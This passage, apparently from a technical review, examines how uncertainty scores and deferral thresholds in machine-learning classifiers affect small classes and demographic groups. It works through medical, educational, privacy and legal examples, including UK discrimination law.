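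A 50-fold rise can still be small in absolute terms. The Bayesian network's median score over all test cells was below 0.0005 after training on balanced data, so even scores that rose this much might not reach a fixed threshold. Dropout had the opposite problem, with a median score between 0.14 and 0.22 on the balanced data even though 99% of its predictions were right.

The result also depends on which cells one counts. Saran and colleagues compared the uncertainty of each class's probability over all test cells, including cells that clearly belonged to another class. By this measure, the Bayesian network's uncertainty about the erythroblast probability rose for only 56% of cells. It rose for 76% for activated CD4+ T cells, a type with more training data than before. The ensemble's uncertainty about erythroblasts fell. The score at the predicted class is more relevant for deferral, since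 a user knows what the network predicted, but it leaves out erythroblasts that the network mistakes for something else.

The second task was to predict which of three proteins binds to a piece of RNA. The number of training sequences for the smallest class, a protein called QKI, barely changed, from 816 to 825, while the largest class grew about tenfold and the other almost threefold. QKI's share of the training data therefore fell from about a third to 7%.

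| Method | Erythroblasts (cut by 78%) | QKI (number unchanged) |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | +5.6 | +4.5 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.0 | +8.2 |
| Deep ensemble | +1.2 | −1.8 |

These are changes in the base-2 logarithm of the score at the predicted class. For QKI, the Bayesian network and dropout became less certain in all five seeds, while the ensemble became more certain in all five. Saran and colleagues count this against the ensemble because they think imbalance should make a method more uncertain. That requirement is fair for the erythroblasts, which lost data, but less clearly so for QKI, which lost none. Extra examples of other proteins could even help a network learn features useful for recognising QKI. The Bayesian network and dropout may have become less certain partly because QKI made up a smaller share of the training data, which makes a network less likely to predict QKI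 and moves its probability away from 1.

Dropout's uncertainty scores depended heavily on its settings. Saran and colleagues changed only which layers of the same trained networks used dropout at prediction time, and at what rate. On the balanced RNA data, the median score was 0.000003 with dropout in the last layer at a rate of 0.25, and more than 600 times higher, 0.0019, with dropout in every layer at a rate of 0.5. Accuracy was 97% in both cases. All four settings they tried raised the uncertainty about QKI in every seed. On the cell data, none of four settings consistently raised the uncertainty about erythroblasts. Tuning could therefore change the overall level of uncertainty without reliably raising it for the depleted class.

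Saran and colleagues then trained a Bayesian network on a more realistic problem with 27 proteins, each with between 148 and 7,354 training sequences. Predictions of rarer proteins tended to be more uncertain, with a rank correlation of −0.59 between class size and median uncertainty score. The median for the five smallest classes was 57 times that for the five largest. When they kept only predictions with a score below 0.1, they retained 57% of the sequences from the five smallest classes and 68% from the five largest.

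Factors other than class size also affected the share of sequences the filter kept. It kept 73% of the sequences for a protein with 314 training examples but 60% for one with 3,740. The network confused proteins from the same complex or family about three times as often as expected. Such proteins often bind to the same RNA, so a sequence may not have a single correct label.

Saran and colleagues' study is the strongest evidence that a Bayesian network can respond to a class's rarity. However, the Bayesian networks needed up to 1,000 passes through the training data, compared with a usual limit of 50 for the other methods, and were sensitive to the learning rate. The study also tested only one prior and one weighting of it, so another Bayesian network might respond differently. Finally, it varied the sizes of classes that the network was trained to tell apart, whereas a network usually doesn't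 predict demographic groups, and a group may share most of its features with everyone else.

### Demographic groups in medical data

Few studies vary a demographic group's share of the training data and then measure how a model's uncertainty about that group changes. The closest recent experiments measure performance instead. *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (2026) describes 105 experiments with seven training distributions and 45 more with mostly young, balanced or mostly older patients. All of them used the same balanced test set, as a study of uncertainty would also need to, but they measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. *Investigating Demographic Bias in Brain MRI Segmentation* (2025) also used training sets with controlled demographics, some with only 30 people, and compared how accurately the models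 outlined a brain structure in each group.

*Real-Time Structural Health Monitoring with Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) reports that epistemic uncertainty rose as a network was trained on fewer samples per experiment. Every part of the data shrank together, however, so the result doesn't show what happens to a small group when a large one remains.

In *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI*, Kundu, Doo and colleagues (2025) trained a network on 217,672 mammograms from Emory University to find suspicious or cancerous changes. The data include about 96,000 images from African American or Black patients and only 384 from American Indian and Alaska Native patients, a 250-fold difference. Yet dropout uncertainty varied only slightly between subgroups.

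Equal uncertainty is not reassuring here, because the model performed worse for some groups than for others. It found only 51% of the positive cases among white patients aged 80 or over, compared with 68% overall. The data contain only 19 positive images from American Indian and Alaska Native patients, too few to say with confidence how well the model works for them.

The flat uncertainty has at least two possible causes besides the network having learned all groups equally well. Dropout's uncertainty estimates may not respond to group size, as in the cell experiment. Also, about 97% of the images are negative, and the network gave the typical negative image a 5% probability of being positive. A subgroup's average therefore mostly reflects negative images with predictions near zero, where boundary suppression keeps the variance small. Reporting the uncertainty separately for positive images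 would be more informative, although 19 images would be very few.

Missing records can prevent an audit from checking a group. *Uncertainty Identifies Difficult Samples Across Methods* (2026) relates the total uncertainty of 3,617 predictions about skin lesions to information about the patients and photographs, but omits skin type because too few records included it. Photographs from one hospital had the highest average uncertainty. When the researchers replaced the white background with black in 16 of these photographs, uncertainty fell for all five methods they tested. If that hospital had mostly treated one ethnic group, an audit could easily have mistaken the effect of the background for a lack of data about that group. The epistemic share of the uncertainty also varied by method. On one of the two tasks, it was 16% for an ensemble and 39% for dropout, although both were about 93% accurate.

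Anthonio, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Uncertainty in Clinical AI*, report a clearer gap between groups. Their model was 15.3% more uncertain about patients at rural or primary care facilities than about those at large specialist hospitals, and they argue that such gaps show which patients a model serves poorly. But the 1,000 patients were simulated, and each of the two groups made up 30% of the simulated population, so a difference in group size can't explain the gap.

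The gap in average uncertainty between rural patients and patients at specialist hospitals comes mainly from missing scans. Anthonio and colleagues set the chance of a missing scan at 45% for rural patients and 10% for patients at specialist hospitals, and designed the model to become more uncertain when a scan is missing. Average uncertainty was 0.741 without a scan and 0.521 with one. Those figures alone would produce averages of about 0.620 for rural patients and 0.543 for patients at specialist hospitals, a gap of 14%. The audit therefore mostly reproduced an assumption of the simulation. The model's higher uncertainty about rural patients also didn't correspond to more mistakes, since its accuracy was 85.5% for them and 82.6% for patients at specialist hospitals.

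## What an uncertainty threshold does to each group

Differences in uncertainty between groups affect people once someone sets a threshold for deferral. The effect on each group depends on how many of its cases score above the threshold and how many of those the model would have got wrong.

### A worked example

Suppose a model is wrong about 10% of the 900 people in group A and 30% of the 100 people in group B, or 90 and 30 errors. A hospital sets a cut-off on the uncertainty score and sends everyone above it to a doctor. The remaining errors are the model's errors on everyone else.

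In group A, the model defers 90 people and would have been wrong about 45 of them. It keeps 810 people and is wrong about 45, or 5.6%. The result for group B depends on its uncertainty scores:

| | Deferred | Errors caught | Kept | Errors left | Error rate among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90 | 45 | 810 | 45 | 5.6% |
| Group B, scores match its errors | 40 | 20 | 60 | 10 | 16.7% |
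| Group B, scores too low | 5 | 2 | 95 | 28 | 29.5% |
| Group B, scores too high | 80 | 28 | 20 | 2 | 10.0% |

When the uncertainty scores match B's errors, the model defers people in B four times as often as people in A. Both error rates fall by 44%, so B's is still three times A's. To lower B's error rate to A's 5.6%, while still catching one error for every two deferrals, the model would have to defer 55 of every 100 people in B.

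If boundary suppression or a poor approximation makes B's uncertainty scores too low, the threshold barely changes B's error rate, and the gap between the groups grows to more than fivefold. An audit of overall error would still look good, because the error rate among everyone kept falls from 12% to 8.1%.

Uncertainty scores that are too high narrow the gap, but 80 of the 100 people in B then wait for a doctor, including 52 whom the model classified correctly. O'Neill and Costello object to confidence-based deferral because it penalises small subgroups in this way. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) also warns that deferral can amplify disparities where uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups. But deferring fewer people in B would leave more of the model's errors in that group uncorrected. A higher deferral rate for one group is therefore not enough to show harm, and an auditor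 also needs the error rate among the people who are not deferred.

A high deferral rate doesn't guarantee that the remaining predictions are accurate. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) tested a model that used conformal prediction and deferred people when it could not narrow the prediction to a single answer. It deferred 3.5% of adults under 40 and 58.6% of those aged 60 or over. Of the predictions it did make for the older group, 44% were wrong.

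The total error rate also depends on the doctor. If the doctor misjudges 20% of the deferred cases, the total error rate is 7% for A. For B it is 29% when the uncertainty scores are too low, and 18% when they match its errors or are too high. The 40 extra deferrals caused by scores that are too high therefore don't lower B's error rate.

Deferral lowers the error rate among the remaining people only if the model is wrong about the deferred people more often than about the group as a whole. This was narrowly true when B's scores were too low, because the model was wrong about two of the five deferred people (40%), compared with 30% of the whole group. If it had been wrong about only one of the five, the error rate among the remaining 95 would have risen to 30.5%.

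### Deferral on five data sets

In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) looked for this kind of failure in trained networks. They chose five data sets in which a misleading shortcut works for most examples. In one, the task is to find fluid around the lung on chest x-rays. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a network can learn to look for the tube. It then fails on patients who have fluid but no tube, who may not have been treated yet.

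The other tasks were to classify celebrities' hair colour, classify birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, detect toxic online comments, and determine whether one sentence follows from another. Each group was a combination of the correct label and the shortcut. The networks did not receive the group labels. Jones and colleagues ranked the cases by the probability of the predicted class.

| Data set | Smallest group | Share of training data | Accuracy of the worst group as coverage fell |
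|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Blond men | 0.9% | Fell |
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | 1.2% | Mixed |
| CheXpert-device | Fluid, no support device | 4.9% | Mixed |
| CivilComments | Toxic, mentions Christianity | 0.9% | Mixed |
| MultiNLI | Sentence follows, contains a negation | 0.7% | Rose slowly |

The smallest group also tended to be the least accurate, except on MultiNLI, where the worst group was usually neutral sentence pairs with a negation.

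Average accuracy rose on all five data sets as the models deferred more cases. On CelebA, however, the network's more confident predictions about blond men were more likely to be wrong. On MultiNLI, deferral helped every group but helped the worst one least. At 50% coverage, that group's accuracy rose from 65% to 75%, while the second-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%. The worst group's error rate was therefore 1.5 times the second-worst group's before deferral and five times afterwards.

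To judge whether deferral had favoured some groups, Jones and colleagues compared each model with a group-agnostic reference. The reference defers as many right and wrong predictions as the model does, but picks them at random, regardless of group. In the worked example with scores that are too low, the model defers 47 of the 120 errors and 48 of the 880 correct predictions. If it had deferred the same share of errors and the same share of correct predictions in each group, B's error rate would have been 21.6% instead of 29.5%. The trained networks also did substantially worse than the reference for their worst groups.

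Jones and colleagues then repeated the tests with Monte Carlo dropout, drawing ten samples for each case. They measured confidence as one divided by the standard deviation of the predicted class's probability. The pattern was the same, but the results were slightly worse, with a larger drop for the worst group on Waterbirds and less improvement on the x-rays.

This is evidence against dropout as a remedy, but weaker evidence about better approximations of the posterior. Because of boundary suppression, ranking inputs by dropout's standard deviation partly reproduces their ranking by an ordinary network's confidence. The study did not test ensembles or variational networks.

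### Why the order of errors matters

Jones and colleagues explain their results with the margin, which is the model's confidence, counted as positive if the prediction is right and negative if it is wrong. For a yes-or-no question, they define confidence as half the log-odds of the predicted class. Confidence is 0 when that class has a probability of 50% and 1 when the probability is about 88%. With a threshold τ, the model defers every case whose margin lies between −τ and τ.

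Raising τ slightly defers some more wrong predictions near −τ and some more right ones near τ. If f is the density of the group's margins and F is their cumulative distribution, accuracy rises when

f(−τ) / F(−τ) > f(τ) / (1 − F(τ))

The left side is the rate at which the model defers its remaining errors, as a proportion of those errors, and the right side is the same rate for its remaining correct predictions. Deferral therefore helps a group when its errors come earlier in the queue than its correct predictions.

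Here is what happens to three groups whose margins follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, when the threshold is also 1:

| Accuracy before deferral | Share kept | Accuracy on those kept |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 62% | 98% |
| 70% | 38% | 83% |
| 40% | 33% | 32% |

The model defers more often on the second group than on the first, and accuracy on the second group improves. But the ratio of the second group's error rate to the first's grows from three to about nine. Accuracy on the third group falls because most of its margins are negative and, for that group, the model is wrong more often when it is confident.

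Jones and colleagues proved that for a wide class of symmetric margin distributions, including the normal, accuracy rises steadily with the threshold if it starts above 50% and falls steadily if it starts below. This fits the blond men in CelebA, for whom the network's accuracy started below 50%. It doesn't explain Waterbirds or the x-rays, where the margins were skewed and the worst group's accuracy first rose and then fell.

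They also showed that, when both groups start above 50% accuracy, the worse group can match the group-agnostic reference at every threshold only if the model defers it more often than the better group at the lowest thresholds. The ratio of the two deferral rates must be at least the ratio of the two error rates. With error rates of 30% and 10%, for example, the model must defer the worse group at least three times as often.

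Rabanser's doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), explains that recalibrating the scores usually doesn't help, because applying the same increasing function to every score doesn't change the order in which the model defers people. In the worked example, the model deferred 40 people in group B and still missed 10 of its 30 errors. With a perfect ranking, it could have caught all 30 by deferring 30 people. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, a standard recalibration method made the probabilities more accurate but did not bring deferral closer to the perfect ranking, whereas an ensemble did. Recalibrating each group separately would change how many people the model defers from each group, but not their order within the group.

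*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025), a paper version of the same analysis, adds that an institution could deliberately use deferral to avoid serving people it doesn't want. The institution could cite the uncertainty score as its reason.

Jones and colleagues had more success when they trained networks with group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation), which minimises the loss of the worst-off group. The groups' accuracies before any abstention were then much more similar, and so were their margin distributions. The worst group's accuracy rose consistently as coverage fell, about as fast as under the group-agnostic reference, although small gaps remained on Waterbirds and the x-rays.

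There were a few exceptions. On MultiNLI, the accuracy of two groups dropped when the model kept very few cases. Jones and colleagues read the 20 examples from those groups with the highest confidence and found that 17 were mislabeled, so the network may have been right about many of them. A more practical limitation is that group DRO requires a group label for each training example.

### Equal coverage is not enough

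A model can defer the same share of every group and still defer the wrong people. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) proved in *The Margin Knows the Background* that groups have equal coverage (the share of cases the model keeps) at every threshold only if the uncertainty score is statistically independent of group membership. A random score meets this condition, but deferring people at random catches errors only by chance.

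They therefore compared uncertainty scores with a baseline that mixes random noise into an ordinary confidence score. An uncertainty score is no improvement if the noisy score gives coverage at least as equal across groups and an error rate at least as low. They tested three vision-language models without training them further. These models classify a photograph by comparing it with written descriptions.

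On Waterbirds, with a target coverage of 80%, using the gap between the model's two highest class scores left the least-covered group 13 to 22 percentage points below overall coverage. Using the highest class score alone reduced this shortfall to between 4 and 6 points. It also raised the overall error rate by about 2 points, without clearly changing the worst group's error rate. In this case, using the highest class score alone did better than adding noise.

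The result did not hold on NICO++, a collection of photographs of 60 kinds of object in six settings. Using the highest score alone raised the error rate in the worst setting by 5 to 7 percentage points. For one of the three models, adding noise to the other score worked better. A score that makes deferral more even on one data set may therefore do more harm than good on another.

The choice of score also affects how often cases from rare classes are deferred. In Toure and Stephens's retinopathy experiment, the share of critical photographs deferred at 80% coverage ranged from 27% to 42% depending on the score.

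### Choosing a threshold for glaucoma

Developers can train a model to decide when to defer, as Madras and colleagues did, instead of setting a threshold on an uncertainty score. Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, compared two learned methods with five uncertainty scores. They used 101,442 photographs of the retina, about 3% of which showed the eye disease glaucoma. For the photographs that the model did not defer, they measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on healthy and diseased eyes.

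At low deferral rates, both learned methods deferred photographs that they would have misclassified. But one got worse when it deferred more than about 15% of the photographs, and the other when it deferred more than about 40%. A penalty setting controls how often these methods defer. Small changes to this setting changed the deferral rate a lot, and each new value requires retraining. One method also learned to defer mostly photographs of glaucoma, whether or not it would have classified them correctly.

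Balanced accuracy rose with the deferral rate when the uncertainty scores came from an ordinary network's confidence, a variational Bayesian network, or SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights a network passes through during training. Balanced accuracy fell steadily when the scores came from Monte Carlo dropout.

The Bayesian network's scores, however, were so small that they were hard to use. Wundram and Baumgartner lowered each threshold in 200 steps, and a single step could make a method defer everything. For the Bayesian network, finer control would have required steps in the fourth or fifth decimal place.

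Boundary suppression probably contributes to this. The score was the variance of the predicted probability, and most of the eyes were healthy. If the sampled probabilities for a healthy eye average 1% with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, the variance is only 0.000025. If most of a group's scores lay between 0.00002 and 0.00003, a threshold of 0.00003 would keep nearly everyone in the group, and a threshold of 0.00002 would defer nearly everyone.

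A hospital can avoid most such jumps by setting the threshold at a percentile of the scores in a validation set, as Sahoo and colleagues did, because then only the order of the scores matters. Coverage can still miss its target because the validation set is a sample. The typical error is about √(c(1 − c)/m) by Rabanser's formula, where c is the target coverage and m is the number of validation cases. For 80% coverage, this is 1.3 percentage points with 1,000 cases and 4 points with 100. Many identical scores can still cause a jump. A percentile of everyone's scores also controls only overall coverage, so a group's own coverage can be much higher or lower.

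Wundram and Baumgartner also added blur and noise to the test photographs. With noise, only SWAG and the Bayesian network continued to improve as they deferred more. On photographs from a different type of camera, no model classified glaucoma well enough to make testing deferral worthwhile.

They conclude that uncertainty methods are a promising alternative to learned deferral, partly because training doesn't involve the deferral decision, so the network can't learn a shortcut for it. That reason is overstated, because Jones and colleagues didn't train their networks to defer, yet the networks' confidence was still misleading for patients without a chest tube and for birds pictured outside their usual habitat. The comparison covers only one data set and two learned methods, and it doesn't measure how well a doctor would decide the deferred cases.

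### Privacy noise and rare classes

Protecting the privacy of people in the training data can make a network's uncertainty estimates rank a rare class's errors incorrectly. Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can change the trained model, and a smaller ε means stronger protection. The usual method caps each example's influence on every training step and adds random noise. The network can still learn a pattern that thousands of records share, but it may fail to learn one that appears in only a few.

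Rabanser illustrates this with 1,000 points from one class and a single, distant point from another. A simple classifier gets the lone point right without privacy protection but wrong with ε at 7, 3 or 1. Its confidence in the wrong answer grows as ε falls and the protection gets stronger, so an uncertainty threshold is least likely to catch the mistake in the most private model.

Rabanser then reduced one class in two image collections, CIFAR-10 and a set of clothing photographs, to between 50% and 1% of its usual frequency, and used an ordinary network's confidence as the uncertainty score. Without privacy noise, the model accepted the rare class last and correct predictions before wrong ones. This is the desired order, although it means that the model defers more often on the rare class.

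As privacy protection increased, the model became less accurate on the rare class and accepted some examples from that class much earlier. When the class was very rare, the model often accepted wrong predictions first. In the worked example, this would be like deferring 40 people in group B and catching only 5 of the 30 errors. The model would then be wrong about 25 of the 60 people it kept, raising its error rate for the group from 30% to 42%.

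Bayesian approximations have their own difficulties with privacy. The members of an ensemble all learn from the same records, so they must share the privacy budget. With five members and a total ε of 7, each trains with an ε of about 3.1, which requires more noise. On the full CIFAR-10 data, Rabanser measured the share of cases a private model could decide while matching the accuracy of a non-private model. With ε at 7, the share was 22% for the ensemble and 25% for Monte Carlo dropout. The best method that used neither reached 29%, so most of the loss in decided cases comes from the privacy noise itself.

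This work began with *Training Private Models That Know What They Don't Know* (2023), which varied the size of a class rather than a demographic group and did not use a Bayesian score in its experiments with a rare class.

### Deferral rates for mathematics students

Threshold deferral does not always produce large differences between groups. In *Knowing When to Defer*, Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) studied models that predict whether a student will answer the next mathematics question correctly. They trained three kinds of network on answers from 11,994 students on the learning platform Eedi and tested them on another 1,493. They ran each prediction 100 times with Monte Carlo dropout and deferred to a teacher the 20% of predictions with the highest variance.

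| Group | Share of predictions deferred |
|---|---|
| Female, male and unspecified gender | 19–22% |
| School years 5–8 | 15–18% |
| School years 9–11 | 22–29% |
| Weakest quarter of students | 16–17% |

Deferral raised accuracy by 2.3 to 3.0 percentage points, from about 72%. The deferred predictions were wrong about 1.5 times as often as those the models kept. This implies that slightly under 40% of the deferred predictions were wrong, compared with about 25% of the rest, so teachers would mostly review predictions that were already right.

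The nearly equal deferral rates for girls and boys show that a single threshold doesn't have to defer one group far more than another. These rates are fair if the models are wrong about girls and boys equally often and rank errors equally well for both groups, but deferral rates alone can't show whether they do.

Mitton and colleagues attribute the rise in deferral with school year to harder questions, and don't consider it unfair. Their other results only weakly support this explanation. Question difficulty explained at most 1.5% of the variation in mutual information between predictions. The entropy of the predictions was also lower on harder questions, because the models confidently predicted that students would fail them. Deferral used variance, which can behave differently from these measures, so harder questions may still be the cause. Comparing older and younger students on questions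 of equal difficulty would be a better test.

Mitton and colleagues take the low deferral rate for the weakest students as evidence that the models don't defer struggling students to teachers by default. But boundary suppression could also explain it. If a model gives these students probabilities of success close to zero, boundary suppression would reduce the variance of its predictions and make deferral less likely. A teacher would then be less likely to review a wrong prediction that a student will fail.

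## Fairness criteria, discrimination law and corrected rules for deferral

A deferral rule can harm people by sending their cases to a human too often, or by leaving the model's mistakes about them unreviewed. *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* (Canetti, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) gives examples of the harm deferral can do. A defendant may stay in jail while the court schedules more hearings, a patient may go through invasive tests, and a delayed loan may hurt poorer applicants most, including those who would have repaid it.

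### Three kinds of equality that conflict

Take again a model that is wrong about 10% of group A and 30% of group B. Suppose that half of the people it defers are people it would have got wrong, until it has no errors left to catch, and that the doctor misjudges 10% of deferred cases in both groups. If the hospital defers 10 of every 100 people in A, the model makes 5 errors on the other 90 and the doctor makes 1, so the total error rate is 6%. The hospital could match B to A in three ways:

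| What the hospital equalises | Share of B deferred | Model's error rate on the rest of B | Total error rate for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferral rate | 10% | 27.8% | 26% |
| Model's error rate on the cases it keeps | 55% | 5.6% | 8% |
| Total error rate | 60% | 0% | 6% |

Each choice leaves the groups unequal in the other two respects. Equal total error may also be impossible. If the doctor misjudged 20% of the deferred cases in B, no deferral rate would bring B's total error below 12%, which is higher than A's error rate without a doctor.

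The total error rate matters most when review is quick and harmless, because people then care mainly about getting the right decision. When deferral means another month in jail, the deferral rate matters too. The conflict disappears if the model starts with the same error rate in both groups and ranks errors equally well in both. Jones and colleagues similarly found that deferral can work well when groups start with equal accuracy. They left the burdens of deferral and the fairness of unequal coverage to later work.

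### Is it unfair to be less certain about one group?

O'Neill and Costello defend a wider posterior for a smaller group as "the rational consequence of having less information". The uncertainty ratio of Kuzucu and colleagues is based on the opposing view that a gap in uncertainty between groups is itself a disadvantage.

Adjusting the scores to remove the gap would add no information. In the earlier drug example, exact inference put group B's response rate at 30%, with a standard deviation of 4.5 percentage points, compared with 1.3 points for group A. If a developer forced B's standard deviation down to 1.3 points, a nominal 95% interval would run from about 28% to 33%. The data support a range of about 22% to 39%, and the narrower interval has only a 43% chance of containing the true rate. Raising A's standard deviation to 4.5 points would avoid false confidence, but it would be like discarding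 all but about 75 of A's 900 patients.

However, defending unequal uncertainty as a reflection of the evidence works only if the scores do reflect it, and scores from approximate posteriors may not. An institution that relies on this defence should therefore check calibration within each group.

Small groups make such checks difficult. If a rule defers 4 of a group's 10 members, for example, a uniform prior gives a 95% interval for its deferral rate of about 17% to 69%. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* uses a standard large-sample test for big groups and a Bayesian estimate for small ones. This gives an auditor an interval that reflects the uncertainty, though it is still wide for small groups.

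Even an accurate uncertainty score doesn't determine who should bear the burden of limited data. Lenders may know little about a group because they have rarely lent to its members. They could collect better data or pay for faster and more careful reviews without overstating what they know. There is therefore a stronger case for equalizing how people are treated than for equalizing their scores.

### What UK discrimination law requires

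*Unequal Uncertainty* examines that treatment under UK law and compares two ways of acting on an uncertain prediction. Under selective abstention, the system withholds the prediction and a human decides without it. Under selective friction, the human sees the prediction with a yellow flag that marks it as uncertain. Both apply when the prediction's entropy exceeds a threshold. A threshold of 0.9 bits, for instance, would cover predicted probabilities between about 32% and 68%.

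The paper applies these to two hypothetical systems, one that predicts whether a borrower will default and one that predicts whether an offender will reoffend. The Equality Act 2010 prohibits two kinds of discrimination that could be relevant to these systems.

Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, such as race or sex. The law generally allows no justification for it. But courts have usually required the criterion to match the characteristic very closely, as pregnancy does sex. Entropy also depends on data quality, sample size and the available features, so *Unequal Uncertainty* considers a claim of direct discrimination unlikely to succeed.

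Indirect discrimination is the more serious risk. It occurs when a neutral rule puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Selective abstention sends some applicants to a slower process that depends more on the individual loan officer, and the paper counts this as a disadvantage. Reducing errors is a legitimate aim, but the lender would need to show that unaided humans make fewer errors on these cases and that less discriminatory alternatives would not achieve the same aim. The paper suggests recalibration, group-specific thresholds and selective friction as alternatives.

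This argument relies on predictions being more uncertain for under-represented groups, which isn't always the case. On COMPAS, for example, the network studied by Kuzucu and colleagues gave more uncertain predictions for men, the larger group. A claimant would therefore need evidence from the system in question, and men might be the disadvantaged sex.

*Unequal Uncertainty* concludes that selective friction is legally preferable because everyone goes through the same process and the human still has the model's information. But selective friction would still flag the same people that abstention would have deferred. If a system flagged 40% of group B and 10% of group A, and a cautious lender reacted by rejecting an extra tenth of the flagged applicants, B would lose 4 loans per 100 applicants and A would lose 1.

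The paper acknowledges this danger and cites research finding that most human overrides are no better than random or favour people who are already advantaged. It also discusses *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS scores in sentencing if the scores came with five written warnings. Such warnings are unlikely to make judges more sceptical, according to the paper, because judges have few ways to evaluate the tool and tend to stay close to a score they have seen. The same doubt applies to yellow flags. The legal case for friction is therefore stronger than the evidence that it improves decisions. The paper recommends studying whether flags change override rates differently across groups.

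Public bodies have a further duty to consider equality before they use a system. In the *Bridges* case (2020), the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached this duty by failing to investigate whether its facial recognition software was biased. The claimant did not have to prove bias. By the same reasoning, a police force buying a tool to predict reoffending should ask the supplier about calibration within groups.

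Data protection law creates a less helpful incentive. Since the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, UK organisations may make most important decisions by machine alone if they offer safeguards, such as a way to contest the result. These requirements don't apply to decisions with meaningful human involvement. A firm could therefore add a reviewer who approves nearly everything, or one whose prejudices increase the risk of indirect discrimination. *Unequal Uncertainty* recommends recording the entropy, whether the system intervened, and whether and why the human agreed with the prediction.

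### Deferring until the error rates match

Deferring some cases can make a model's own errors equal across groups. Canetti and colleagues start with a risk score that is calibrated within each group and consider four measures: the false positive rate, the false negative rate, the positive predictive value (the share of flagged people who have the outcome) and the negative predictive value (the share of cleared people who don't). When the outcome is more common in one group, an imperfect model that decides every case generally can't equalise all four.

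They prove that deferral removes this obstacle for the cases the model does not defer. Setting two thresholds for each group, and deferring everyone whose score falls between them, can equalise both predictive values. To equalise all four measures, the model defers people at random, with a probability that depends on their score and group, so that the remaining people have the same distribution of scores in every group.

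Here is how that works for two invented groups of 100 people:

| Score | People in group C | People in group D | Kept from each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 50 | 20 |

The expected number of positives is 41 in C and 59 in D. After deferral, each group has 70 people left, of whom 35 are positive, so any threshold applied to both groups gives equal results on all four measures. But the model has deferred 30 people from C with a score of 0.2 and 30 from D with a score of 0.8, and nobody with a score of 0.5, where its predictions are least certain.

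Canetti and colleagues found the same pattern in COMPAS scores for 5,278 defendants. To match the distributions, they had to defer about 25% of all cases if they deferred equal shares of Black and white defendants, and about 36% if they deferred only Black defendants. Most of the people deferred had very high or very low scores. The rule with two thresholds per group deferred fewer than 20% of cases, mostly those with middle scores, but it was much stricter towards Black defendants.

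Equality among the kept cases can also mislead. Suppose a model wrongly flags half of the healthy people in a group. If it clears the other half, its false positive rate is 50%. If it defers them instead, its false positive rate among the kept cases is 100%, although it has flagged the same people. Counting deferrals as correct would give 50% either way, but this makes sense only if the doctor is very accurate. The guarantee doesn't cover the doctor's decisions, and the whole process still can't equalise all four measures unless it is perfect or the outcome is equally common in both groups.

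In *Classification with abstention but without disparities*, Schreuder and Chzhen (2021) instead minimise errors subject to limits on deferral and on disparate impact. Their method adjusts the scores of an existing classifier using data on people whose outcomes are unknown. They prove that, with enough of this data, the method meets its fairness and deferral targets however poor the original classifier is. This guarantee is useful for a small group with few recorded outcomes, but the accuracy of the decisions still depends on the original classifier. In their experiments, moderate deferral was enough to avoid the usual trade-off between accuracy and fairness.

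### Training for the final decision

Learning to defer, the method of Madras and colleagues described earlier, targets the total error rate. They add a fairness penalty to its training loss:

loss = errors of the final decisions + α × unfairness of the final decisions

Unfairness is the average gap between groups in the false positive and false negative rates, and α sets how much weight it gets. The model can therefore learn to defer less often for a group that the human treats badly, which makes deferral rates unequal by design.

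Madras and colleagues ran their experiments on COMPAS and a set of patient records. One stand-in for the human was more accurate than the model but had no fairness training, and they trained another to be strongly biased. Learning to defer gave a better combination of accuracy and fairness than rejection learning. With the biased stand-in, the model deferred on the two groups at different rates to counteract the bias.

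The researchers made a third stand-in unreliable for some people by reversing its decisions 30% of the time for younger defendants in COMPAS and for men in the patient data. Models that learned to defer sent it more of the people it judged reliably and fewer of the others. The best combinations were more accurate than either the model or the stand-in alone, even though the stand-in was less accurate overall than the model. They also had the highest accuracy for the worst-off of four subgroups.

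This approach fits the total-error criterion best, but it depends on knowing how the human decides. The stand-ins erred in consistent patterns that a network could learn, while a real judge might change over time or react to the model. A small group would also provide few examples of the judge's mistakes.

A simpler version keeps the original scores and sets two deferral thresholds for each group. Madras and colleagues tried 1,000 random combinations of thresholds, chose the best on half of the test data and evaluated it on the other half. This version couldn't account for the unreliable stand-in's errors, because its rule uses only the score, which doesn't indicate which people the stand-in judges badly.

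### Rare classes and rarely used experts

Other methods set thresholds by class instead of by group. *A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem* (2013) gives each class its own minimum probability and defers the case if no class reaches its minimum. Suppose the model needs a probability of at least 20% to diagnose a rare disease and at least 90% to declare a patient healthy. It then diagnoses patients whose probability of disease is at least 20%, clears those at 10% or below, and defers those in between. An ordinary confidence threshold would instead defer patients whose probability of disease is around 50%, a level few patients may reach when the disease is rare.

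Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown*, limit the deferral rates of actual positives and actual negatives separately, and search for the thresholds that best rank positives above negatives within those limits. A hospital could use their method to stop the model from deferring nearly every sick patient, without having to estimate how much harm each kind of error does. Neither method equalises anything between demographic groups, and a group with an unusual pattern of symptoms could still receive confident wrong predictions.

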